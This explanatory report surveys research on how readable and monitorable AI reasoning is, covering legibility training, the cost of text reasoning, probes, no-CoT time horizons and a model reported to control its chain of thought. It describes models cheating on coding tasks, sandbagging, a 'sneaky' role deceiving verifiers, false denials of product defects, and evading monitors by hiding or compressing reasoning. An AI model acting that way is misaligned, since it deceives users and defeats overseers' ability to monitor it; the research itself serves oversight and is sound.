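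Text made up of ordinary words can also be hard to follow if the model leaves out steps. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic questions. They gave two much weaker models progressively longer openings of each chain and recorded how often these models could finish the problem correctly.

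The chains of more accurate models tended to help the weaker models less. The correlation was −0.39, and it hardly changed when the researchers controlled for chain length. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but its chains ranked 11th for helpfulness. A strong model can apparently skip steps that a weaker model needs.

Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are important exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the third-highest accuracy and the most helpful chains, and DeepSeek-R1, with nearly the same accuracy, ranked third for helpfulness. Both wrote long, repetitive reasoning, so strong reasoning can be easy to follow if the developer accepts the extra tokens. Roytburg and colleagues also used only problems that all the large models had solved, where a strong model can most easily leave steps out. It might have to write down more steps on harder problems.

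### Training models to write solutions others can check

A developer can also reward legibility directly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, were the first to measure the trade-off. Working at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family, they began by training a model on grade-school mathematics with a reward only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate as training went on, especially on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably. This training made the model's writing longer as well as stranger, so the change is hard to explain as a shift to an efficient shorthand.

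Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model together with a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was right. The large model alternated between a helpful role, where it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky role, where it earned a reward for convincing the verifier with wrong ones. The researchers retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution in every round, so the tricks that had fooled it gradually stopped working.

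After several rounds, people could check the helpful solutions as well as they could check solutions from before training, and the model solved many more problems than at the start. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts it at 20 percentage points, with accuracy of about 60% instead of 80%.

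Much of this gap may come from the training method rather than plain language. One set of weights had to learn both to solve problems and to deceive the verifier, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this is why the helpful solutions became less accurate towards the end of each round. The model also had no private working space, so it had to reason in the same text that it was trying to make convincing. Kim and Lee suggest that letting the model think before writing its solution might have narrowed the gap.

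Kim and Lee tested a related remedy, which divides the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution so that a verifier can check it. With small, old models, the solver got 57.0% of grade-school problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, so making the solutions checkable barely reduced accuracy. A single model trained much like Kirchner and colleagues' scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, but they noticed that the translations became shorter and better organised.

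This kind of translator helps a user check whether an answer is right. It is much less useful for monitoring the model's intentions, because the training only requires the translation to reach the same answer as the solver. The translator can get full reward for a tidy argument that the solver never used, while the solver's own reasoning stays as hard to read as before.

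## What it costs to keep reasoning readable

Researchers use "monitorability tax" to mean two different costs. The first is the extra computing a developer may have to pay for when replacing a large model with a smaller one that thinks for longer in text. The second is any capability a developer loses by refusing to build a model that reasons in hidden states. The extra computing is fairly easy to measure because both models exist, but the lost capability is harder to measure when nobody has built the hidden-state model.

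### Paying in computing

One can write the computing cost as a ratio:

tax = computing the easier-to-monitor model needs ÷ computing the harder-to-monitor model needs

Both models have to solve the same share of the same problems. A tax of 1 means that readability costs nothing, and a tax of 1.5 means that it takes 50% more computing. All the figures in this example are invented:

| | Large model | Small model |
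|---|---|---|
| Weights | 100 billion | 20 billion |
| Tokens written per problem | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| Problems solved | 70% | 70% |

A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each weight. The large model therefore does 2 × 100 billion × 2,000 = 400 trillion operations per problem, and the small one does 2 × 20 billion × 15,000 = 600 trillion. The tax is 600 ÷ 400 = 1.5.

The same tradeoff can also be measured as a loss of capability. With 600 trillion operations per problem, the large model could write 3,000 tokens and might solve 73% of the problems. If a developer chose the small model and used the same amount of compute, the share of problems solved would be 3 percentage points lower.

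The ratio doesn't account for time. If the small model writes each token three times as fast as the large one, it still takes 2.5 times as long to finish, and that delay may be a bigger problem for users than the bill is for the developer.

The tax can also be less than 1. GPT-5.6 Luna needs about 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol for similar scores, so it would be cheaper overall if each of its tokens cost less than about 56% as much as Sol's. But a small model may be unable to solve 70% of the problems however long it thinks. The tax is then undefined, and the developer has to accept a less capable model.

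### How OpenAI scores monitorability

The tax is only worth paying if the small model really is easier to monitor. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the company describes 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, that measure this. They are of three types:

- **Intervention.** Researchers change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought that the change affected the model's behaviour.
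- **Process.** Experts list the few ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems that would work, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used.
- **Outcome property.** The monitor has to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether a model cheated on a coding task.

The score is called g-mean², the square of a geometric mean. In its basic form it multiplies two rates:

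g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor doesn't flag. Suppose a model cheats on 40 of 100 coding tasks, and the monitor flags 32 of those and 6 of the 60 honest attempts. The rates are 32/40 = 0.80 and 54/60 = 0.90, so the score is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged everything would catch every case of cheating but score 1 × 0 = 0. One that flagged half the attempts at random would score 0.25.

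In intervention evaluations, the score adjusts the true positive rate because a model may give the hinted answer even without the hint. Suppose it gives that answer in 6 of 30 runs without the hint and 15 of 30 with it. The hint then accounts for about 9 of the 15, or 60%, and we shouldn't expect a monitor to find its influence in the other six.

OpenAI needed two attempts to get the correction right. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that the original method kept every problem on which the hint seemed to have any effect. A hint that does nothing will seem to have an effect about half the time by chance, and the monitor then loses points for failing to find an influence that wasn't there. The new method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is real and the other 40% to calculate the score. This removed an apparent fall in monitorability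 late in one reinforcement learning run, on a test of whether models deliberately underperform. By that stage the model had mostly stopped underperforming on purpose, leaving the monitor almost nothing to detect.

A chain of thought can score high without containing everything the model computed. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Any monitor that can supply that fact can still follow the reasoning.

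OpenAI found its own reasoning models fairly easy to monitor overall. Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and models that thought for longer were usually easier to monitor. But the models were very hard to monitor in a test of whether they reveal that they are going along with a user's opinion in ethical disputes.

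### Small models that think for longer

To study the effect of size, OpenAI trained a family of models in which the largest used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The larger models had more layers and longer hidden states. OpenAI then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding problems.

A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down, which could make it harder to monitor. But a very small model could also be hard to monitor if it uses its chain of thought badly.

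OpenAI ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks. It then compared monitorability scores at equal capability, measured by average success on graduate-level science questions, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and programming contests. In general, a smaller model at higher effort could match a large model at low effort and was easier to monitor.

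OpenAI calls the additional computing a "monitorability tax". It also applies the term to the loss of capability, since the developer could have used the same computing to let the large model think for longer, making it slightly more capable but much harder to monitor.

Over the range that OpenAI tested, written steps could replace some of a larger model's hidden computation, but this took more compute. That result is what one would expect if reasoning in text limits efficiency. The experiment is weaker evidence about continuous thoughts or loops, because every model in it reasoned in text.

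The evidence also has some weaknesses. OpenAI trained only one model of each size, so differences between sizes could partly be luck. The medium-sized model's results differed noticeably from the others, and OpenAI thinks luck may be the reason. The capability tests covered the same subjects as the training, and a small model that keeps up on familiar problems might fall behind on unfamiliar ones. OpenAI didn't consider how long users would wait. The comparison predates the new method for removing chance effects.

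Follow-up questions may be a way to get more readable reasoning with less compute. OpenAI asked models questions after they had answered, such as whether they had relied on a hint, and let the monitor read the new chain of thought as well. This improved monitorability, especially when the model had first answered at low effort. The monitor gained less when it saw only the model's reply to the follow-up. A developer could ask such questions only about suspicious cases, instead of having the model reason longer on every request. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

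### What a developer loses by refusing latent reasoning

Measuring the lost capability requires comparing models that reason in text with models that reason in hidden states. The two should take the same amount of compute to train and to run, but few published comparisons meet even one of these conditions. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) provides two new comparisons. The table lists them with the most useful earlier ones.

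| Comparison | What was equal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe: text against CODI, in separate Llama models with 1 billion weights | Starting model | On arithmetic, text scored 59.4% with 30 tokens and CODI 56.0% with 13 |
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe: text against Coconut or CODI, in models that can use either | Model and training data | Text was 3.5 to 29.3 points better on arithmetic |
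| *Latent-GRPO*: text against soft tokens | Starting model, with reinforcement learning for both | Soft tokens were 4.2 points better with 70% fewer steps |
| Loopie: looped against standard | Training tokens and, roughly, training time | The looped model was ahead after 600 billion tokens |
| SMELT: looped against standard | Training computation | The looped model needed 6.8% to 18% less for the same quality of prediction |

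None of the comparisons with vectors gives both methods the same amount of computation. In the first row, text scores 3.4 points higher but takes more than twice as many steps. CODI might catch up if it could make use of more vectors, or text might fall behind if it were limited to the same number of steps.

The second row is a better test of what the vectors add. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after continuous thoughts. On arithmetic, Coconut's vectors changed accuracy by less than a point compared with answering immediately. CODI's vectors raised GPT-2's accuracy by 5.9 points but lowered Llama's by 2.4. On the logic test ProsQA, vectors beat written reasoning in most of the models, but immediate answers did just as well as vectors, so a developer could avoid continuous thoughts there without losing accuracy.

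The result for soft tokens is the strongest evidence that refusing latent reasoning has a cost, although it leaves out the cost of training.

SMELT gives the clearest estimate for loops. By its figures, a developer who avoids them needs about 7% to 22% more training computation. Looped models still write out their reasoning, so avoiding loops may add little readability if the number of loops is small.

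On this evidence, a developer who avoids latent reasoning uses some extra computing and may lose a few points of accuracy. The studies tested models well below the frontier, so they don't rule out a much larger loss in frontier models.

### Reading the vectors

The drawbacks of refusing latent reasoning would matter less if people could read the vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read them in models trained with the Coconut and CODI methods. They converted each vector into the ten tokens the model would have been most likely to write at that point.

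In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. The most likely tokens for three of the model's vectors were 30, 40 and 70, in that order.

To repeat this for a whole test, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that works backwards from the answer. It looks for 70, then checks whether 30 and 40 appear earlier, and then looks for the numbers that produce those. When a model had answered correctly, the program found a complete correct solution 65% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. It found solutions taken at random from other problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so the ten-token lists weren't long enough to contain just any solution.

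For these percentages, the program could take starting numbers from the question. When it could not, the figure fell from 93% to 65% for the best model and to between 8% and 17% for the other three. Those three stored intermediate results but usually not the numbers used to calculate them.

The program needs the correct solution in advance, which a monitor usually wouldn't have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore designed a second method, which guesses what calculation a vector contains and then tests the guess by changing the question. If a vector contains 10 × 3, changing the question so that Carmen solves 4 crosswords instead of 3 should change the vector's value from 30 to 40. They tested each step with three such changes. In the most readable model, they found a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when they required only one of the three tests to succeed, and for 67% when they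 required all three.

The method did much worse on wrong answers, by as much as 62 percentage points for that model. An unreadable set of vectors could therefore serve as a warning of a mistake, but mistakes are also what people monitoring a model most want to understand.

The models and the task give two further reasons for caution. Both training methods train the vectors to replace human-written steps, so their resemblance to those steps is unsurprising. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that a model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining might be much harder to read. The larger of the two Coconut models was also harder to read than the smaller one, by up to 49 points, although CODI showed little difference between sizes. Arithmetic is also unusually easy to decode because its intermediate results are numbers, whereas a plan to deceive someone would have no single token to look for.

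### Monitoring without the text

A monitor doesn't need to reconstruct the whole argument if it can detect the behaviour that matters. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested this on versions of a one-billion-weight Llama model. Some versions reasoned in text. Others reasoned in vectors, using either CODI or SIM-CoT, a variant that trains each vector to match one written step.

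Ferreira and colleagues added to each question a remark in which the user suggests an answer, and the monitor had to detect whether the suggestion had changed the model's answer. The suggested answers were all correct, so the monitor couldn't just look for mistakes. Some of the original models rarely followed the suggestions, so the researchers first trained all of them to do so.

Ferreira and colleagues compared several monitors. Some were language models that read either the written reasoning or a rough translation of the vectors into tokens. Others were probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states. The researchers trained all the monitors in the table on labelled examples from the familiar tests. The table gives each monitor's chance of ranking a randomly chosen case with the behaviour above one without it, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

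| Monitor | Maths, familiar test | Maths, new test | General questions, familiar test | General questions, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of written reasoning | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Reader of CODI's translated vectors | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model that writes | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Probe on CODI | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Probe on SIM-CoT | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

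(The scores for familiar tests come from subtracting the changes that Ferreira and colleagues report from the scores for new tests.)

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that how well a model could be monitored depended more on the task and on access to the model's hidden states than on whether it reasoned in text. Results on the familiar tests support this. Reading the text worked very well in mathematics and poorly on general questions, while probes of the hidden states did fairly well on both.

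When a mathematics model followed a suggestion, its answer contradicted the last line of its working 79% of the time, compared with 4% when the suggestion made no difference. On general questions, the model could usually produce a plausible argument for whatever answer the user suggested, which explains the difference between the tasks. Written reasoning is therefore less useful to a monitor when many different arguments could support the same answer.

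The new tests are less favourable to latent reasoning. On unfamiliar general questions, the probe on SIM-CoT did little better than guessing. The CODI probe's score fell by 0.17, compared with 0.05 for the probe on the model that writes out its reasoning. Latent reasoning may therefore make a monitor less reliable on inputs it wasn't trained on.

All these monitors were also trained on many labelled examples of the behaviour they were meant to detect. In mathematics, an ordinary language model without this training still scored 0.88 on the familiar test by reading the written reasoning. Being able to detect behaviour without labelled examples is one of the main attractions of readable text, because developers can't collect examples of misbehaviour they haven't thought of, and a probe trained to detect one kind of behaviour may not detect another.

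Ferreira and colleagues studied only one small model and one kind of influence, and they did not study looped transformers. They also point out that vectors are often unnecessary for answering general questions, so the models that use them may have had little hidden reasoning to detect. The accuracy scores are consistent with this explanation. Before the extra training, a model that answered immediately scored 68.3% on the general questions, compared with 66.4% for CODI and 62.9% for the text model.

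Relying on hidden states also limits who can monitor a model. A developer can put a probe on its own model, but an outside evaluator usually can't unless the developer allows it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends letting qualified outsiders see the relevant details of a model's architecture so they can check whether it reasons in some way other than text. Developers have already shared raw chains of thought with the evaluator METR in a pilot assessment. Anthropic has said that it would generally try to share architectural information that was highly relevant to a risk assessment, but that such information could easily leak. Readable text avoids part of this problem because an evaluator can use it without learning how the model works.

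### Making the text more informative

A developer who keeps written reasoning still has to decide how much the model should write. Shorter chains of thought are cheaper, but they may leave out information needed for monitoring.

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used three methods to train models with 4 to 8 billion weights to reason more briefly. The first cut off any attempt that exceeded a fixed length, the second gave the model a target length in each prompt, and the third rewarded attempts for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem. They then added misleading cues to new questions, such as a claim that most doctors favour a particular diagnosis, and used g-mean² to score how well a monitor could detect the cues' influence.

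In most cases, the chains of thought stayed about as easy to monitor even when they became much shorter. In one example, the model cut its reasoning by about 70% with no change in monitorability. A model needs only one sentence to admit that a cue influenced it, and the shorter chains usually kept that sentence. Monitorability fell when the training shortened the reasoning very heavily. How far it fell depended on how much the model had cut relative to its old length, so a model could write more than another and still be harder to monitor.

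However, the shorter reasoning was usually less helpful for predicting a model's answers to related questions. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues had other models make these predictions with and without the chain of thought, the chain helped less than before training in 11 of 15 cases, mainly because the trained models had become less consistent. Before training, one model predicted diabetes almost entirely from blood glucose. Afterward, glucose still appeared in its chains of thought as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and no description of its reasoning could have made them predictable.

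Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to make chains of thought more informative through further training. Their method has the model answer each question several times and rewards a chain of thought for making its own answer more probable than the other chains do:

reward = (1/|o|) × log(p_own / p_average)

Here |o| is the answer's length in tokens, p_own is the answer's probability after its own chain, and p_average is its average probability after all the chains for that question. Suppose the model writes four chains, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the answer is equally likely after all four chains, the reward is zero, because knowing which chain the model wrote doesn't help predict the answer.

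The method focuses on the least informative chains. It also penalises the model for changing which answers tend to follow a given chain of thought, so the model can't easily give ordinary words new private meanings. The training doesn't use a monitor's judgements or examples of bad behaviour.

Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. This lowered its monitorability on graduate-level science questions from 3.79 to 3.48, on a scale from 0 to 4 that combines how complete and how understandable the reasoning is. The result does not necessarily contradict those of Lewis-Lim and colleagues, because the two scales measure different things. A chain of thought can lose marks on Anwar and colleagues' scale for skipping steps and still reveal that a misleading cue affected the answer.

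The new training then recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the savings in tokens. On AIME problems it recovered only 24% and kept 73%. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved:

| Version of GPT-OSS-120B | Science questions | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4% | 77.9% |
| Original, after monitorability training | 49.6% | 80.8% |
| Trained to be brief | 44.3% | 58.8% |
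| Trained to be brief, then monitorability training | 46.6% | 64.2% |

The differences between the first two rows are too small to mean much, since AIME has only 60 problems over the two years. Training the model to be brief lowered its scores far more than training it for monitorability did. The monitorability training recovered a little of that loss, presumably because the model began to write more again.

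After monitorability training, the original model's chains of thought on the science questions grew from an average of 71 sentences to 115. If the sentences stayed about the same length, generating them takes about 1.6 times as many tokens, with a similar increase in computing. The benefit of the extra text is less clear. The share of chains containing at least one passage that measurably affected the final answer rose from 42% to 46%, which could easily be chance. With a stricter limit on how far the model's behaviour could change, the chains grew only to 81 sentences, and the share rose to 43%.

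The benefit was clearer in a test on a smaller model, where monitors had to predict from part of the reasoning whether the final response would be safe. The better of two monitors improved from 64% to 75% on one set of harmful requests, and by about 5 points on two others. The model also gave fewer unsafe responses on two of the three sets. In a separate experiment, with a model previously trained to deny product defects to customers, false denials fell from 56% to 25% of the relevant conversations. A monitor caught 93% of the remaining false denials, up from 40%. The training can therefore change a model's behaviour as well as how well its reasoning explains that behaviour. This is useful when the old behaviour was bad, but it makes the method harder to use when the developer wants to keep the model's behaviour.

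Anwar and colleagues used models with deliberately created problems, so the method may work less well on problems that arise naturally in stronger models. They also leave open whether highly monitorable reasoning can be concise. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) provides some support for the general approach. It reports that three other training methods generally improved monitorability, by amounts that depended on the model and the monitor.

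Ordinary reinforcement learning may also make reasoning easier to monitor, even when developers aren't aiming for that. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) attributes this partly to models reasoning in narrower, more predictable ways. But it found that letting a model write longer texts during training could improve its performance but shrink the gain in monitorability. In that case, the developer would have to choose between a more capable model and one that is easier to monitor, even though both reason in words.

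## Whether the cost rises as models grow

Nearly all the costs measured so far come from small models, each tested once, so it is unclear whether they will grow, shrink or stay the same as models get larger and better trained. The longest run of evidence is on a related question, how much reasoning models can do without writing any of it down. If that amount grows, people who monitor written reasoning will see less of what a model works out, even if no developer adopts vectors or loops.

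### Tasks that models can do without writing

Ward, Gould and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. The tasks covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, using software tools, and safety-related skills such as hiding a message in ordinary text. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

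The researchers measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. They had recorded times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples of real ones. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

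Here P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t, and k controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the model's no-CoT time horizon.

GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to about an hour. Across all models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with an interval from 167 to 691 days. The trend changed little when Ward and colleagues dropped any single model or used only questions with measured human times. Doubling times for individual subjects ranged from 246 to 387 days.

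The researchers also tried a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on human times. They had OpenAI's o3-mini attempt each question eight times with a chain of thought, and used the length of the shortest successful chain to measure the question's difficulty. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 could correctly answer half of the questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens. This token horizon doubled every 437 days, with an interval from 341 to 571. The interval is narrower partly because it leaves out uncertainty in o3-mini's token counts.

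Both horizons measure knowledge as well as reasoning. A person may need several minutes to work out something that a model has memorized, and some of the benchmarks test factual recall. On the other hand, reasoning models rarely have to answer at once, so better prompts might reveal more ability to do so. A long horizon also doesn't mean that a model hides its reasoning. Ward and colleagues note that some models write out reasoning they don't need.

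### Why text can matter more and reveal less

Models have improved about twice as fast when they write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues compare their result with the 182-day doubling time that METR researchers found for software tasks done with a chain of thought. A quantity that doubles every D days grows by a factor of 2^(730/D) in two years.

| Work | Doubling time | Growth in two years |
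|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning, best estimate | 373 days | 3.9 times |
| Without written reasoning, slow end of the interval | 691 days | 2.1 times |
| Without written reasoning, fast end of the interval | 167 days | 21 times |
| Software tasks with written reasoning | 182 days | 16 times |

Suppose a model has a horizon of 3 minutes without writing and 5 hours with it (the second figure is invented). According to the best estimates, two years of progress would raise these to about 12 minutes and 80 hours. The ratio between them would grow from 100 to about 400, so writing would account for even more of what the model can do.

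In the same two years, though, a task that takes people 8 minutes would go from probably needing text to probably not needing it. Harmful tasks don't get longer as models improve. Deciding whether to obey an instruction takes about as much thought in 2028 as in 2026, but by 2028 a model might no longer write out the deliberation that a monitor could once read. Models can therefore depend more on text for their hardest work while becoming harder to monitor on easier work.

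Ward and colleagues think three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning might be enough for a model to decide whether a situation looks like a test, or which of several visible options to take. They doubt it is enough for a long-term plan to gain power or to collude with other copies of the model. Their trend reaches about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, and they expect 25 minutes to allow much more subversion.

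The difference between the two growth rates is less certain than the best estimates suggest. The interval for work without text includes 182 days, and the gap would be narrower if the true value were at the interval's fast end. The tasks also differed, since METR used long software jobs and Ward and colleagues mostly used questions with short answers. But it is plausible that the gap widened, because the two rates separated after GPT-4, when developers began to get most of their gains by having models reason in text.

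### Astra's jump

The next model, GPT-6 Astra, was far ahead of the trend. According to its OpenAI system card, AISI measured a no-CoT horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, against 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. At one doubling every 373 days, a rise of that size would take more than three years, but both models came out in 2026. AISI's December estimate for Astra is higher, at about 40 minutes.

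OpenAI also reports AISI's warning that the September figure may be inflated by contamination, which is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. If Astra had seen some of the competition problems, it could have remembered the answers, and the horizon would partly measure its memory.

Members of Ward's team then ran Astra on 37 of their own benchmarks, as they describe in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026). Some of the accuracy scores were:

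| Test, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual patterns) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder visual patterns) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science | 64% | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
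| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Many of the largest gains were on tasks that take several dependent steps. In the lookup test, Astra followed chains of up to ten links without a mistake. Remembered answers to mathematics problems can't explain that result, although answers to other public tests might have leaked into training too. The researchers used a new prompt to tell Astra to answer immediately. Earlier models didn't get this prompt, so it may account for a little of the difference, though the researchers doubt it changes the analysis.

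These scores were hard to convert into a horizon because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the benchmarks include few long tasks. The curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks put the horizon at 2.5 hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks of tasks that take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. They think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

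One reader objected that the fitted curve did not predict what the researchers had assumed. The researchers replied that Astra already fails at many short puzzles, so it would surely fail at some very long ones. When they varied the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks, the median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. Removing the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered lowered the estimate to 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it leaves out the tasks Astra does best. All these estimates are above GPT-5.5's 3 minutes, but the exact ratio is not reliable.

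The chance of success also falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at the horizon. For Astra's adjusted curve, h is 18.7 minutes and k is about 0.55, so the formula gives an 80% chance of success on tasks of a minute and a half and a 34% chance on tasks of an hour. A developer could therefore be fairly sure that a model could not do a task silently only if the task was much longer than the horizon.

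Meaningless text can extend the horizon further. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question, Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by 12 points. The numbers were part of the input, so the model processed them all at once. They gave it more places to compute in parallel but did not lengthen the chain of dependent steps. But filler made almost no difference to Astra's score on the lookup test, which it had already mastered, and ten added numbers lowered its score on a test of strategic scheming by 14 points.

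### Measured falls in monitorability

A longer no-CoT horizon lets a model leave its reasoning out of the text, but doesn't show that it does. OpenAI's finding that Astra is less monitorable than Sol is more direct evidence. OpenAI's earlier research found that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor, and Astra tends to write less than Sol. In one set of coding tests, it used fewer reasoning tokens at every effort setting above zero.

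AISI measured how well models control their chains of thought by telling them to follow a constraint while reasoning. Astra complied in 93% of cases and Sol in 48%. In one of OpenAI's examples, models had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" without reasoning about the question. GPT-5.5 and Sol mentioned William Clark in their chains of thought anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

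That question needs little more than memory, so the model could use its whole chain of thought for something else. Control over the chain of thought weakens as reasoning gets longer. According to 凤凰网, AISI found in December that recent models still had difficulty leaving out specified content across tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra evades monitors more successfully than Sol when told to, but perhaps mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

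Astra's reasoning is also more compressed than that of Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI's testers could generally understand it, but they found more phrases with no clear meaning, some of which would probably make sense in context. They had limited time and could not complete their tests of Astra as an agent. They did not directly test whether Astra evades monitors and made no claim about its overall monitorability. OpenAI found the overall decline, and AISI's results help explain how it could happen.

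By December, AISI had tracked the properties that monitoring relies on in tests of several frontier models. Taylor and colleagues report that many of them are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May. The evidence on control comes from models given explicit instructions, and 凤凰网 notes that AISI gives no figures for how often models exercise such control in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

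Model size also seems to matter. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that larger models had more control over their chains of thought. This fits its earlier finding that smaller models are generally easier to monitor than larger ones of equal capability.

### Better prediction and silent reasoning

The link between progress and monitorability may run through pretraining. Developers can track pretraining with perplexity (lower is better):

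perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token at position i. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives each a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4.

Predicting text well sometimes requires calculation. The answer page of a schoolbook might print 133 for the pencil problem without showing the working. To predict 133, a model has to multiply, subtract and divide within a forward pass, and pretraining rewards it for doing so. The trillions of tokens in its training data include many results given without their derivation, so a model with lower perplexity should reason better without text.

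Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that lower perplexity and some architectural changes improve a model's reasoning without a chain of thought. They also report that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. They call reasoning without a chain of thought and controlling it imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model may have an ability and not use it. Taken together, they say, the results indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

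OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its own models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity as a measure that developers could share when they set safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's chart as showing little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 and was very large by GPT-6.2.

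This history fits the two growth rates. While perplexity barely changed, OpenAI's models advanced mainly by writing longer and better chains of thought, and the gap between what they could do with and without written reasoning widened. When pretraining began to improve again, their ability to work without written reasoning jumped.

The fit is not perfect. If the no-CoT horizon kept growing at its average rate in the years when perplexity was flat, it would have grown several times over, so something other than perplexity must have helped. The chart may also be misleading, because models that split text into tokens differently don't have directly comparable scores, and OpenAI says it had only a small amount of held-out text to test on. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

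### Does capability alone explain the drop?

The Stack quotes OpenAI's Micah Carroll describing Astra as both a very large advance in capability and an important loss of monitorability. Any developer who builds an equally capable model should expect the same loss if the advance caused it, but could avoid the loss if it came from a particular design or training method.

The case that capability is the cause is strongest for silent reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the pseudonymous draganover collects evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining consistently do better without a chain of thought once fully trained. If so, a developer would make a model harder to monitor just by making it better at predicting text. But draganover also argues that architectural changes, such as the loops Astra reportedly uses, can add to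 the effect.

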